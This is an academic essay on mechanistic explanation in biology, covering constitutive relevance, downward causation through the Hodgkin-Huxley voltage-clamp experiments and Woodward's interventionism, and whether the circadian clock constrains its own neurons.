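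Their criterion also misses some components, as they acknowledge. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without it, pedaling would not move the bicycle, but pedaling does not change the bracket, so a top-down experiment will not identify it as a component. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component and as causally between the pedaling and the motion. Baumgartner and Casini have the stronger argument here. If pedaling has no effect on the bracket, the bracket isn't causally between pedaling and anything else. If it counts merely because the motion depends on it, then gravity and air temperature should count as well. Admitting only conditions that are parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but the revised criterion no longer requires components to be parts of a given whole.

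### Changing an input and changing an input-output relation

Baumgartner and Casini's main objection is that the tap is not an intervention on the phenomenon, though they accept that it can be an ideal intervention on the input. They take the phenomenon, on the new account, to be the relation between input and output. One can write this relation as a function, output = *f*(input), where *f*(tap) is "backs up" and *f*(no tap) is "carries on". Tapping the worm changes the input and the output but not *f*. To change *f*, a researcher would have to make the same tap lead to a different output, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain.

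If this is right, researchers who tap worms never manipulate the phenomenon they are studying. The old criterion was supposed to depend on manipulating the phenomenon and its components in turn, but the new one doesn't require manipulating the phenomenon at all.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on what "the worm's behavior" refers to. It can mean a particular episode, such as this worm's backing away just now, or the standing relation *f*. Craver and colleagues use ψ for a process that runs from input to output, which sounds like an episode, but they also describe the upper level as a level of input-output relations. They say their account concerns particular events and has yet to be extended to types of events. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the theory of interventions is about variables, which can take different values on different occasions, so particular events cannot be used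 in their place.

If the behavior is an episode, a tap does change it, in the sense that the episode would not have happened without the tap. But the whole has not acted on its part, because the tap started the episode and ALML's firing is one of its stages. If the behavior is *f*, the tap does not change it, and the firing is just what *f* involves when the input is a tap. Rewiring would change *f*, but a researcher rewires a worm by altering the connections among its neurons. She can change *f* only through the parts and their organization, much as Baumgartner and Gebharter argued about wholes in general. The objection is therefore correct about what a tap does, but it does not support top-down causes.

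The same act can be an input or a change to *f*, depending on the time scale. If a long series of taps left a worm less responsive, each tap would have been an input, and the series as a whole would have changed *f*.

### How much of constitution is left

The revised account also loses the mutual dependence between part and whole that, under the old criterion, was supposed to distinguish constitution from causation. Now the neuron depends on the tap and the movement depends on the neuron, so all the dependence runs one way. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that finding components has become the ordinary problem of finding the causes that lie between two events, for which statisticians and computer scientists already have methods.

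Şerban agrees with the diagnosis. She argues that the new account removes the incoherence only by replacing a hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence of causes in time. She examines classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals, and finds that those which satisfy the new criterion establish causal mediation, where one thing affects another through a third. These experiments don't require talk of constitution. She considers several defenses, including appeals to levels and to the special explanatory value of constitution, and rejects them all. In her view, this does no harm to research on mechanisms, whose strength lies in careful methods for tracing causes across many scales.

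Baumgartner and Casini instead look for a better definition of constitution. They turn the obstacle that defeated the old criterion into the definition. On their No De-Coupling theory, a set of parts constitutes a phenomenon if every cause of the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member of the set, and if this stays true however many more causes researchers add to the analysis. The set must also contain no idle members, and its activities must lie within the phenomenon in space and time. Researchers would keep looking for something that changes the worm's touch response without affecting any of the listed neurons and muscles. If a long search turns up nothing, constitution is the best explanation of the failure. Serban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, favored this theory over Craver's original criterion. Şerban's view has since changed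 considerably, and now leaves nothing for such a theory to capture.

The No De-Coupling theory preserves a non-causal relation and can also exclude things from a mechanism. Craver once used mutual manipulability to argue that changes in blood flow are not part of the mechanism of a mental task, because a person could still do the task if someone prevented those changes. The revised criterion cannot support that verdict, because it is only a sufficient condition, and failing to meet it does not show that something lies outside the mechanism. But the No De-Coupling theory fits the top-down experiment less well. Kistler makes a relevant complaint about a related account, which Baumgartner and Casini developed with Krickel and which requires the part and the whole to change at the same moment. Researchers who tap a worm record the neuron a few milliseconds after the tap and the movement later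 still, because they are tracing an influence through time, not looking for simultaneous changes.

Şerban seems right that the experiments reveal only causal links. But there is still constitution here, as there was in Hal's match, because of what the name of the behavior covers. "Touch response" names what happens on the path from the tap to the backward movement, so whatever happens on that path, including ALML's firing, is part of the response. This kind of constitution requires little, and experiments can't detect it directly, though some may have hoped they could.

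Harinen, who proposed the three-variable reading years before Craver and colleagues adopted it, was more willing to call the result causal. He separates two relations that are often both called "interlevel". The first is between a mechanism's behavior and all its components taken together, and Harinen agrees that it is not causal. The second is between the behavior and a single component, and he argues that this one is causal. Craver and colleagues use nearly the same diagram but deny that any causation crosses levels. The causal facts are the same on both accounts, and the disagreement seems to be largely about whether the tap is part of what the whole worm does. If it is, the arrow from the tap to ALML runs downward. Craver and colleagues hold that the tap lies outside the process, so the arrow has no vertical direction.

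Krickel's top-down condition in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* raises a similar question. It requires that some stage of the whole's behavior cause the component's activity. This works well for Hal, whose opening serve causes his later glucose use. In the worm, ALML responds so early that the whole animal does hardly anything before it. The only earlier stage is the touch itself, and it is debatable whether being touched is something the worm does.

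### Whether the levels can be rebuilt

Kistler thinks that the revised account eliminates levels as well as downward causation. If the touch response just is a chain of activities in neurons and muscles, then by the same reasoning ALML's firing just is a chain of molecular activities, such as changes in the shape of ion channels, and each of these is a chain of something smaller. Repeating this substitution leaves a single chain at whatever level is lowest. "Touch response" and "ALML fires" would then be labels for parts of that chain, with no causal role of their own. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism. He points out that there may be no lowest level, and that if fundamental physics is the lowest, the concept of causation may not apply there. He also thinks nihilism fits badly with biology, where researchers prod whole worms and watch them move.

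Even if the touch response just is a chain of activities, it does not follow that it is only a label. Heat just is the motion of molecules, and it is still real. Likewise, if the chain exists and the touch response is identical with it, then the touch response exists too. But Kistler is right that the diagram from tap to movement contains no variable for the response as a whole, so it cannot show how the response is related to the neuron.

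He proposes restoring the levels in two steps. The first is to build a small causal model for each candidate component, noting each variable's level and when the researcher manipulates or measures it. In the top-down experiment, she touches the head of the millimeter-long worm at time *t*₁ with an instrument about the size of the head. At *t*₂ she measures ALML with a tool suited to single neurons, such as an electrode. At *t*₃ she watches the whole worm back up, perhaps through a magnifying glass. The bottom-up experiments give the remaining links. The second step is to merge the small models into one. The researcher may add a non-causal link from ALML's firing to the touch response if ALML lies inside the worm, its firing falls between the touch and the movement, and the experiments show that the firing is a causal intermediary between them.

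This is a sensible description of how a model with several levels could grow out of purely causal evidence, and it states the non-causal step that the other diagram leaves to the reader. Its weak point is the idea that the tap belongs to the level of the whole worm because the instrument is the right size. Kistler defines levels by parts and wholes, and the neuron is not part of the instrument. He speaks of downward causal influence here, but his experiment shows only that an event at the worm's head caused a later event in a neuron, which Craver and Bechtel would readily accept.

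In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa replies to Kistler by asking whether the revised criterion describes how scientists actually find components or only states sufficient conditions. If it only states sufficient conditions, Kistler's point that biologists believe in whole worms is irrelevant, because such conditions need not match anyone's practice. But Aizawa doubts that philosophers of science would have much use for conditions that scientists do not use. He suggests reading Craver and colleagues more generously, as offering sufficient conditions that scientists do use, and he thinks Kistler's objection then stands. Craver and colleagues could answer that they still recognize levels and merely allow for mechanisms without a well-defined whole, such as the erosion of a riverbank. Aizawa replies that the debate was originally about things like worms, which do have a well-defined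 whole.

He also doubts that paired experiments are the usual way to find components. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that fire more when light falls on the center of the area they respond to, and less when it falls on the edge. Barlow used them to explain why the same spot looks brighter against black than against gray. A gray surround puts light on the edge of the area, which reduces the cell's firing. He inferred that the cells were part of the mechanism because, given what he already knew, that would explain the effect. He did not show frogs such spots and record what happened as they saw the contrast, or silence the cells to see whether the effect went away.

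Aizawa's examples show that matched experiments are not the only way to identify a component, which Craver and colleagues never denied. The examples also suggest that the worm is an unusually favorable case, since researchers can tap it, record its neurons and kill them one at a time. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the nerve impulse in 1952, they could control the voltage across a nerve membrane and measure the current, but they could not measure the flow of sodium ions directly, so they had to infer what the components were doing.

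## Whether membrane voltage acts downward on ion channels

Hodgkin and Huxley controlled the voltage across a nerve membrane more directly than anyone can control a worm's touch response. Ion channels are parts of the membrane, proteins that let particular ions through when they open, yet whether they open depends on the voltage across the membrane. The physiologist Denis Noble described this dependence in 2006 as downward causation, and Woodward has since made it the main example in his defense of the idea.

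For Woodward, causation runs downward if an intervention on a higher-level variable would reliably change a lower-level one. In his theory, only variables can be causes or effects, because only they take different values. Things such as membranes and channels are not variables, but the voltage across a membrane is, and so is the ease with which ions pass through its channels.

### The loop between voltage and conductance

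At rest, the inside of a nerve fiber is electrically negative relative to the outside. If a stimulus makes it less negative, sodium channels open and sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further. Soon the sodium flow shuts off, potassium channels open, and potassium ions flow out, which brings the voltage back down. This rise and fall is the action potential.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, gave an equation for the current through one square centimeter of membrane:

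*I* = *C* (d*V*/d*t*) + ḡₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + ḡₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

- *I* is the total current, with outward current positive, and *t* is time.
- *V* is the voltage across the membrane, measured in millivolts above its resting value.
- *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, so the first term is the current that charges or discharges it.
- The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium ions, by sodium ions and by a small "leak" of other ions. Each is a conductance, or ease of passage, multiplied by a driving voltage.
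- *V*ₖ, *V*ₙₐ and *V*ₗ are the values of *V* at which the three currents would stop.
- ḡₖ and ḡₙₐ are the largest possible potassium and sodium conductances, and *g*ₗ is the constant conductance of the leak.
- *n*, *m* and *h* are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the largest conductance is available. When the voltage rises, *m* and *n* go up, while *h* goes down and ends the sodium flow.

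A second equation describes how *n* changes:

d*n*/d*t* = α(1 − *n*) − β*n*

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical picture for it. Suppose potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are all in the right position. Then *n* is the proportion of particles in position, α is the rate at which the others move in, and β is the rate at which particles move out. They warned that this picture was probably not correct. For the larger argument, what matters is that α and β depend on the voltage:

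α = 0.01(10 − *V*) / (exp[(10 − *V*)/10] − 1)  and  β = 0.125 exp(−*V*/80)

Both rates are per millisecond. (Hodgkin and Huxley counted a rise in voltage and an outward current as negative, so the signs are reversed in their own formulas.)

At rest, *V* is 0, α is about 0.058 and β is 0.125. Movements in and out balance when *n* is α/(α + β), or about 0.318, so *n* settles there. Its fourth power is about 0.010. Hodgkin and Huxley's value for ḡₖ was 36 millisiemens per square centimeter, so the potassium conductance at rest is about 0.37. If someone holds the membrane 50 millivolts above rest, α becomes 0.407 and β becomes 0.067. Then *n* settles at 0.859, its fourth power is 0.544, and the conductance is about 19.6, more than fifty times the resting value. Their figures for one actual fiber rise by a similar factor, from 0.24 at rest to 13.27 at 51 millivolts.

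The conductance takes time to reach that value. By the same equations, it is only about 2.7 at one millisecond after the voltage jumps and about 15.4 at five milliseconds.

The two equations form a loop. Voltage determines how fast *n* changes, *n* determines how much potassium current flows, and the current changes the voltage. If voltage is a property of the whole membrane and conductance is a property of its channels, influence runs both down and up.

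### How the clamp cuts the loop

During an ordinary action potential, voltage and conductance change together, so observing them doesn't show which affects which. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, an electronic device that supplies whatever current is needed to hold the voltage at a chosen level. As the textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential* recounts, they recorded from inside the squid's giant nerve fiber and varied the sodium outside it to work out how much of the current sodium carried. While the voltage is constant, the charging term in the membrane equation is zero, so the current the clamp supplies matches the flow of ions through the membrane.

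Ions still flow through the channels of a clamped membrane, but the clamp cancels their current, so it no longer affects the voltage. In Woodward's terms, the clamp "breaks" the causal arrow from the channels to the voltage and leaves the arrow from the voltage to the channels intact. If the channels' conductances still change when the researcher sets a new voltage, the voltage is affecting them.

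The clamp might still affect the channels without acting through the voltage, because it passes current through the membrane and the current might open them. Hodgkin and Huxley had evidence against this. When they held the voltage fixed and reduced the sodium outside the fiber until the sodium current reversed direction, the current still rose and fell with the same time course. They also found that returning the voltage to rest brought the conductances down at any stage of the response. They concluded that the membrane's permeability depends on the voltage, not the current.

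Researchers can also test the upward effect of channels on voltage by altering the channels by molecular means and measuring the voltage with the clamp off. With the clamp on, the same alterations change the conductances but not the voltage.

Some prominent defenders of mechanistic explanation consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model excellent for prediction but lacking in causal or explanatory content. *Potential Controversies* (2022) argues that it is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. Woodward's argument depends only on the causal claim, which the clamp experiments support independently of the equations. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of *n* partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the early delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the added complication. A different exponent would change the predicted conductances somewhat,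 but voltage would still affect them.

### Independent fixability

Woodward accepts Lewis's requirement that causes and effects be distinct, but he thinks that logical connection and parthood are poor tests of distinctness. Under his alternative, independent fixability, variables count as distinct if interventions could set each one to any of its values, whatever values other interventions gave to the rest. A combination of values counts as possible even if the laws of nature would normally prevent it, unless logic, mathematics, meaning or the structure of the situation rules it out.

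Voltage and conductance pass the test, because the conductance can differ while the voltage stays the same. Immediately after the clamp raises the voltage by 50 millivolts, the potassium conductance is still about 0.37. Some milliseconds later, at the same voltage, it is close to 19.6. If the researcher has blocked the potassium channels, it is near zero at that voltage.

*Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (Rellihan, 2024) gives a wheel and one of its spokes as an example of a pair that fails the test. Nobody can set the positions of the wheel and the spoke independently without breaking the wheel. A simple interventionist rule would still make the wheel's position a cause of the spoke's position, because turning the wheel moves the spoke.

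The membrane's total potassium conductance also fails to qualify as a cause acting on its potassium channels. It is the sum of their conductances, so no one can fix the conductance of every channel and then choose a different total. Voltage is also a property of the whole membrane, but it is distinct enough from the channels to act on them, so being a property of a whole does not disqualify a variable.

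Woodward applies the test to voltage, conductances and currents together, which seems to be a mistake. Potassium conductance is the potassium current divided by the driving voltage, so if ion concentrations are constant, a researcher who has fixed the voltage and the conductance cannot also choose the current. Voltage and conductance still pass the test as a pair, which is enough for his argument.

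### Realization independence

The same voltage can result from many different arrangements of charge, which philosophers call its "realizations". Woodward requires that all, or almost all, of them have the same effect. Otherwise, the instruction "set the voltage to 50 millivolts" would be ambiguous, because its result would depend on how someone carried it out.

The condition involves a higher-level variable *U*, lower-level details *L* and an effect *E*. Interventions on *U* and interventions on *L* must each be able to change *E*. But once an intervention has fixed *U*, any further change in *L* that is compatible with the fixed value of *U* must not change *E*.

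The temperature of a gas meets this condition with respect to its pressure. A full description of the gas would give six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum. At a given temperature and volume, further variation in those numbers barely changes the pressure.

Raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the arteries in a simplified example that Woodward borrowed from Spirtes and Scheines. The example assumes that low-density cholesterol (LDL) builds up plaque in the arteries and that high-density cholesterol (HDL) reduces it. A diet that raised a patient's total cholesterol by adding LDL would make her arteries worse, but a diet that raised it equally by adding HDL would make them better.

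Woodward claims that, given the membrane voltage, the electric fields of individual atoms and molecules in the membrane make no further difference to the channels' gating or to the overall shape of the action potential. His claim allows the voltage to vary locally, as long as the variations don't matter for these effects. Hodgkin and Huxley's experiment with reduced sodium gives some support, since the sodium current kept the same time course at the same voltage even though the fluid outside contained less sodium.

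The condition probably has exceptions. A channel responds to the electric field where it sits, and a very unusual arrangement of charge could conceivably produce the usual overall voltage but an unusual field around one channel. Woodward allows for such rare exceptions. He also holds that whether the condition is met depends on the effect being explained. A single voltage may be enough to explain the overall shape of an action potential, but it can't explain how signals behave in the branches of a neuron, which researchers model by dividing the cell into as many as 1,000 compartments.

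Realization independence bears on a version of Kim's exclusion argument. The clamp can't change the voltage without moving charges, so perhaps only the charges act on the channels. *Downward Causation Defended* (Woodward 2021) replies that this worry rests on a misunderstanding of interventions where one variable depends non-causally on another. To test whether voltage adds anything to the effect of the charges, someone would have to change the voltage while keeping every charge in place, which is impossible. Voltage and the exact arrangement of charge fail independent fixability, so they don't belong in one causal model as competing causes.

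This reply is convincing partly because Woodward's conclusion is modest. He claims only that an explanation in terms of voltage loses nothing compared with one in terms of charges, provided the details of the charges make no further difference, and that nobody could carry out the detailed calculation anyway. He considers his conditions necessary for downward causation but doubts they are sufficient, because a variable could meet them and still be a scattered collection of features that no one could measure or manipulate as a unit. He admits he doesn't know how to state the missing condition precisely.

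### Unrolling the cycle in time

Like the loop between Hal's playing and his glucose use, the loop between voltage and conductance runs over time. This becomes clear once each variable has a time attached:

voltage now → conductance slightly later → voltage slightly later still

For a short interval Δ, and with no current from outside, the model's equations are approximately:

*n*(*t* + Δ) = *n*(*t*) + Δ[α(1 − *n*(*t*)) − β*n*(*t*)], with α and β taken at *V*(*t*)

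*V*(*t* + Δ) = *V*(*t*) − (Δ/*C*) × (the sum of the ionic currents at *t*)

Everything on the right belongs to an earlier moment than what is on the left. The voltage at one moment helps determine *n* at the next, and that *n* helps determine the voltage after it, so no value depends on itself. Hodgkin and Huxley also calculated the action potential in time steps, of about 0.02 milliseconds during the steep rise and up to 1 millisecond during the slow oscillations at the end.

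Woodward mentions a very short delay between a change in voltage and the channels' response, which the model leaves out by having α and β take their new values at once. But the model includes a longer delay that serves his purpose better, because *n* takes several milliseconds to approach the steady value set by the new rates.

He doesn't think attaching times is right for every cycle. A two-way arrow can also represent a pair of predictions about interventions. Setting the higher-level variable breaks the upward arrow, and the lower-level variable should respond. Setting the lower-level variable breaks the downward arrow, and the higher-level variable should respond. The clamp tests the first prediction for the membrane, and altering the channels tests the second.

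Woodward interprets the link between a monkey's rank and its serotonin in the same way. A drug that increases a monkey's serotonin makes it rise in the hierarchy. For the other direction, he imagines moving a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller animals, where it would gain rank and its serotonin should increase. This intervention would be much less surgical than the voltage clamp, because a new troop could also change the monkey's diet, fighting and stress, any of which might affect its serotonin without going through rank.

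### How much of the dispute is about the word "downward"

Woodward defends downward causation, but he agrees with Craver and Bechtel that a whole mechanism doesn't act on its own parts. He also agrees that the motion of a body of water doesn't cause the motion of one of its molecules. He claims, however, that voltage and conductance are not related as whole and part. Although a channel is part of a membrane, it is hard to see what it would mean for a conductance to be part of a voltage.

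Craver and Bechtel could accept the whole causal story. The voltage is a separation of charge across the membrane, and the resulting electric field pulls on charged material in the channels. Hodgkin and Huxley inferred something like this from how sharply the membrane responds. A change of only 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance by about 2.7, as if something with about six elementary charges were moving in the field. When the channels open, ions pass through, and their movement alters the separation of charge. At each step one thing affects another that is not part of it, so Craver and Bechtel would not need to appeal to constitution, which they used to explain Hal's glucose.

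*The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* (2019) proposes that such channels allow "branching" causation, in which what happens next depends on biological context, to arise from physics that has no such branching. The clamp experiments show that a channel's behavior depends on voltage, which is part of its context, but the movement of a charged particle in an electric field is ordinary physics, and the experiments don't show that anything beyond physics is involved.

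Whether the effect of voltage on conductance is "downward" depends on how one assigns levels. Woodward assigns them mainly by composition, which puts the membrane above the channels it contains. But Hodgkin and Huxley wrote when the membrane's composition was still unknown, and the conductance in their equation belongs to a square centimeter of membrane, just as the voltage does. The equation therefore relates two properties of the same patch. To find an effect of the whole on a part, one has to consider a single channel. On the modern reading, *n*⁴ is the probability that a potassium channel is open, and raising the voltage by 50 millivolts increases it from about 1 percent to 54 percent. Woodward's theory allows effects of this kind, because a cause may fix only the probability of an outcome.

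The size of the "whole" that acts on a channel also varies. The membrane equation assumes that the voltage is the same along the entire fiber, and Hodgkin and Huxley's experimental arrangement ensured that it was. When an action potential travels down a fiber, the voltage differs from place to place, and each channel responds to the voltage across the small patch of membrane around it.

Craver and Bechtel would rank a channel below a behavior of the membrane, such as firing an action potential. The voltage at a given instant is one of the quantities that change during that behavior, not the behavior itself, so its effect on a channel takes place inside the mechanism. Craver and Bechtel would call this effect intralevel and Woodward calls it downward, but all three can agree about every experiment on the membrane.

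Amin finds Woodward's position unstable. He thinks it odd to say that the voltage across the membrane affects the channels but the membrane itself does not, merely because the channels are part of it. He argues that the membrane and its channels are either causally related or not. Woodward has a good answer, which is that "the membrane affects its channels" doesn't specify which features are involved. The claim is true if it means that voltage affects conductance, but false if it means that the membrane's total conductance affects the conductance of each channel. Saying that one thing causes another is harmless when everyone knows which variables the speaker has in mind, but with wholes and parts it often obscures the point in dispute.

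Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, would drop the ban on whole-to-part causation. He counts it among many general rules about causes that scientific theories have violated. Newton, for example, thought it absurd that one body could act on a distant body with nothing in between, yet his theory of gravity became the standard example of such action. Norton's history is a good reason to distrust rules that philosophers lay down in advance. But the membrane is not a counterexample to the ban, because a voltage doesn't have conductances as parts.

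One of Woodward's disagreements with Craver is substantive. Voltage and conductance appear to satisfy mutual manipulability, Craver's original test for components. The channels lie inside the membrane, setting the voltage changes their conductance, and changing their conductance changes the voltage. By that test the relation should be constitutive, but Woodward thinks it is plainly causal. He adds that systems with causal cycles generally seem to pass the test.

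Craver could reply that his test concerns what a whole does, and that having a certain voltage is not an activity. This reply is not very strong, since maintaining a resting voltage does look like something a membrane does. The membrane also shows why the test goes wrong. Baumgartner and Casini's objection to ideal interventions on wholes doesn't apply to voltage, because the clamp can raise the voltage by 50 millivolts before the conductances change. But this is possible only because the conductances don't constitute the voltage. The top-down half of Craver's test therefore works for the membrane precisely because the relation is causal rather than constitutive.

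### States defined by their effects

Independent fixability may exclude more than Woodward intended. Rellihan argues that it conflicts with role functionalism, the view that to be in a mental state is to be in some state with the right causes and effects. On a simple version, to be in pain is to be in a state that is caused by tissue damage and causes avoidance behavior.

One variable represents whether a person is in pain, and another represents whether she shows avoidance behavior. Independent fixability requires that one intervention could produce pain while another prevented avoidance. But the functionalist's definition of pain rules out pain without avoidance, so the two variables are not distinct and pain can't cause avoidance. Under the same definition, pain does cause avoidance, so the functionalist is committed to a contradiction.

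The nerve activity that realizes pain doesn't have this problem, because it could occur without avoidance if a surgeon cut its connection to the muscles. But a role functionalist can't identify pain with this activity, because on her view pain is the role, not whatever fills it in humans.

Woodward discusses a similar case, the desire to drink beer. Philosophers once argued that this desire can't cause drinking because the two are logically connected. Woodward replies that people can want beer without drinking it and can drink it without wanting it, for example out of politeness, so the variables pass his test. He grants that if drinking conceptually implied the desire, the relation would not be causal. Rellihan's functionalist builds that sort of connection into the definition of pain.

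A functionalist could try to repair the definition by saying that pain causes avoidance only with a certain probability. Rellihan answers that the definition then ties pain to the probability, and no one can produce pain without that probability. This answer seems to overlook another option, which is to define a state as pain if it usually leads to avoidance in creatures of that kind. A researcher could then cause pain in one person and prevent her from avoiding anything, and her state would still be pain because it leads to avoidance in most people. The contradiction affects definitions that tie each instance of pain to its effect, and functionalists don't have to adopt such a definition.

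Realization independence raises a separate problem. Functionalists usually hold that very different states could be pain in a human, an octopus and a cyborg. Rellihan points out that these states are not interchangeable, since putting the cyborg's state into a human nervous system would more likely cause a seizure than avoidance. By contrast, different arrangements of molecules at the same temperature can replace one another without affecting a thermometer.

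The prospects are better within one species. Woodward uses findings on macaques to argue that an intention can have the same effect even when individual neurons fire differently, as long as their combined activity is the same. That could be enough for human pain to count as a cause of human behavior. It would not be enough for a single property of pain shared by humans, octopuses and cyborgs to count as a cause, which is what Rellihan thinks functionalists want. He leaves open whether functionalists or interventionists should revise their view.

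## Whether the circadian clock constrains its own neurons

Voltage can act on ion channels because the two are distinct. A rhythm shared by thousands of neurons is harder to separate from them, because it seems to consist only of their activity. In mammals, the master clock for daily rhythms is the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN), a small paired structure in the brain. In mice, it has about 10,000 neurons on each side and receives signals directly from the retina. Destroying it eliminates the mouse's daily rhythms.

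Each SCN neuron contains its own clock. Two proteins, CLOCK and BMAL1, switch on the genes *Per* and *Cry*, from which the cell makes the proteins PER and CRY. These join, enter the nucleus and stop CLOCK and BMAL1 from working, so the cell makes less PER and CRY. Once enough of the existing PER and CRY has broken down, the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about a day.

### Neurons apart and together

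Bechtel's *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!* describes a 1995 experiment in which David Welsh and colleagues separated SCN neurons and spread them over an array of electrodes. The neurons kept oscillating, but their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours. If the fastest and the slowest had started together, they would have been half a cycle apart after about 56 hours, and a population with periods this varied soon has no detectable rhythm as a whole.

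In a slice of SCN tissue, where more of the connections survive, the neurons stay synchronized. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2007 by making cells glow when the gene *Per2* was active. The neurons in a slice brightened and dimmed together, while dispersed neurons did so at different times. In an intact animal, the clock varies by only three to five minutes a day.

Neurons in the SCN influence one another partly through VIP, a small signaling molecule. VIP released by one neuron binds to receptors on others and starts a chain of reactions inside them that changes how fast they transcribe *Per*. A neuron with a 22-hour cycle must slow down to match the rest, and one with a 26-hour cycle must speed up. Either the network's rhythm acts on each neuron, or the neurons only act on one another.

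A model that Gonze and colleagues published in 2005 makes the alternatives easier to compare. Each model neuron has a clock gene whose messenger RNA, *X*, leads to a protein that leads in turn to a repressor, *Z*. The amount of *X* changes like this:

d*X*/d*t* = (production, which *Z* holds down) − (breakdown) + *aKF*/(*b* + *KF*) + *L*

- *L* is the effect of light.
- *F* is the average amount of transmitter that all the neurons have released. If neuron *i* contributes *V*ᵢ and there are *N* neurons, *F* = (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₙ)/*N*, where the last term is the *N*th neuron's.
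- *K* is the strength of the coupling, and *a* and *b* are constants. The coupling term grows with *F* and levels off at *a*.

With *K* at 0, the neurons did not affect one another, and their periods had a standard deviation of 1.17 hours. With *K* at 0.5, they all synchronized.

*F* is the model's closest counterpart to "the network's rhythm", and it affects each neuron. It also satisfies Woodward's conditions fairly well. One neuron supplies only 1/*N* of the average, so *F* is almost entirely distinct from that neuron's own state. Any set of contributions with the same average has the same effect, but only because the model makes the simplifying assumption that transmitter reaches every neuron equally. In To and colleagues' 2007 model, the signal weakens with distance, so a neuron is affected mostly by those near it, and two networks with the same overall average can affect it differently.

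The SCN may not always have a single rhythm that could act on its neurons. Another model separates the SCN's core, which receives signals from the retina, from its outer shell. After a simulated 12-hour time shift, the core returned to normal in two days but the shell took more than ten, so the two regions kept different time for over a week. Bechtel points out that none of these modelers used the idea of levels. They started with equations for a single neuron and added terms for its input from other neurons.

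### Termite jaws and a rolling wheel

Emergentists would say that such a description leaves something out, because they hold that wholes have properties and causal powers that go beyond those of their parts. The psychologist Donald Campbell named downward causation in *"Downward Causation" in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974). His best-known example is the jaw of a soldier termite or ant, which is so specialized for fighting that the soldier can't feed itself and depends on workers. Chemistry explains how each protein in the jaw forms, but explaining why those proteins occur there in that arrangement requires mentioning how levers work and how the colony divides its labor.

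In Campbell's account, natural selection links the levels by acting through the whole organism. How well an animal's jaws worked affected whether it survived, and therefore which genes and proteins later generations had. SCN neurons presumably have VIP receptors for a similar reason. Animals whose clock cells kept time together were more reliably awake when there was food to find, and they left more descendants.

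This is a good explanation, but Campbell saw that it involves causation in an unusual sense. He allowed that the effect runs downward only if many generations are treated as a single moment. If each generation is considered separately, earlier organisms affect which neurons exist later, and no whole acts on its own present parts. Selection affects which kinds of neurons exist but doesn't alter any particular neuron, so we can't conclude from it that a clock's current rhythm slows down one of its current neurons.

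In *A Modified Concept of Consciousness* (1969), the neuroscientist Roger Sperry compared nerve impulses in a conscious brain to the atoms of a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its atoms along, whatever each atom would have done on its own, and Sperry thought that the brain's present overall activity carries nerve impulses along in the same way.

Sperry's wheel carries its atoms along as it rolls. Its shape matters, because the same atoms arranged as a cube would not roll. But the shape is the arrangement of the atoms, and forces between neighboring atoms maintain it. SCN neurons are a better example for Sperry than the wheel, because joining the network changes how each neuron's internal clock runs. They still leave his question open, because the other neurons, rather than the network as a whole, may cause that change.

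### Kim's exclusion argument

The standard objection to emergentism is the exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He wrote about minds and brains, but philosophers have applied the argument to wholes and parts in general. Let R be the rhythm of the SCN at some moment, N the states and connections of all its neurons at that moment, and E a change in *Per* transcription in one neuron an hour later. An emergentist thinks that R causes E. Kim's premises, adapted to this case, are:

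1. *Distinctness.* R is not the same thing as N.
2. *Dependence.* N settles what R is. The rhythm can't differ unless something about the neurons differs.
3. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. For E, this is N together with whatever reaches the SCN from outside.
4. *Exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event has two independent causes.
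5. *No coincidence.* E is not like the death of a man whom two assassins happen to shoot at once.

It follows that R does not cause E. An emergentist might then claim only that the rhythm causes the later rhythm, not anything in a single neuron. Kim answers by using the second premise again. The later rhythm depends on the later states of the neurons, so the earlier rhythm can cause it only by causing those states, which is downward causation.

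Woodward's reply, that the voltage and the charges are not competing causes, amounts to rejecting the fourth premise. One can also reject the first. If the rhythm is identical to the neurons' organized activity, it causes whatever that activity causes, so there are no competing causes. But the rhythm then has no causal power beyond that of the neurons. Kim accepted that a whole can do what none of its parts can, as a ten-kilogram table has effects that none of its molecules has. His argument is therefore consistent with 20,000 coupled neurons keeping better time than any one of them. It rules out only a rhythm that contributes something in addition to the coupled neurons.

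### Constraints in place of forces

Most recent defenders of top-down effects say that wholes *constrain* their parts rather than push them around. A constraint is a condition that limits what parts can do without being used up. For example, a slope limits where a marble can roll, and the rolling doesn't use up the slope.

The idea of constraint comes from mechanics, where physicists count the independent ways something can move. Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, give a particle six of these "degrees of freedom", three for moving along the axes of space and three for turning around them. Two separate particles have twelve, but if a rigid bond joins them, they move as one body and have six. Constraints can also make new things possible. Winning and Bechtel cite Cliff Hooker's observation that a skeleton prevents many of the movements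 an octopus can make, but allows walking and throwing because it gives muscles something to pull on.

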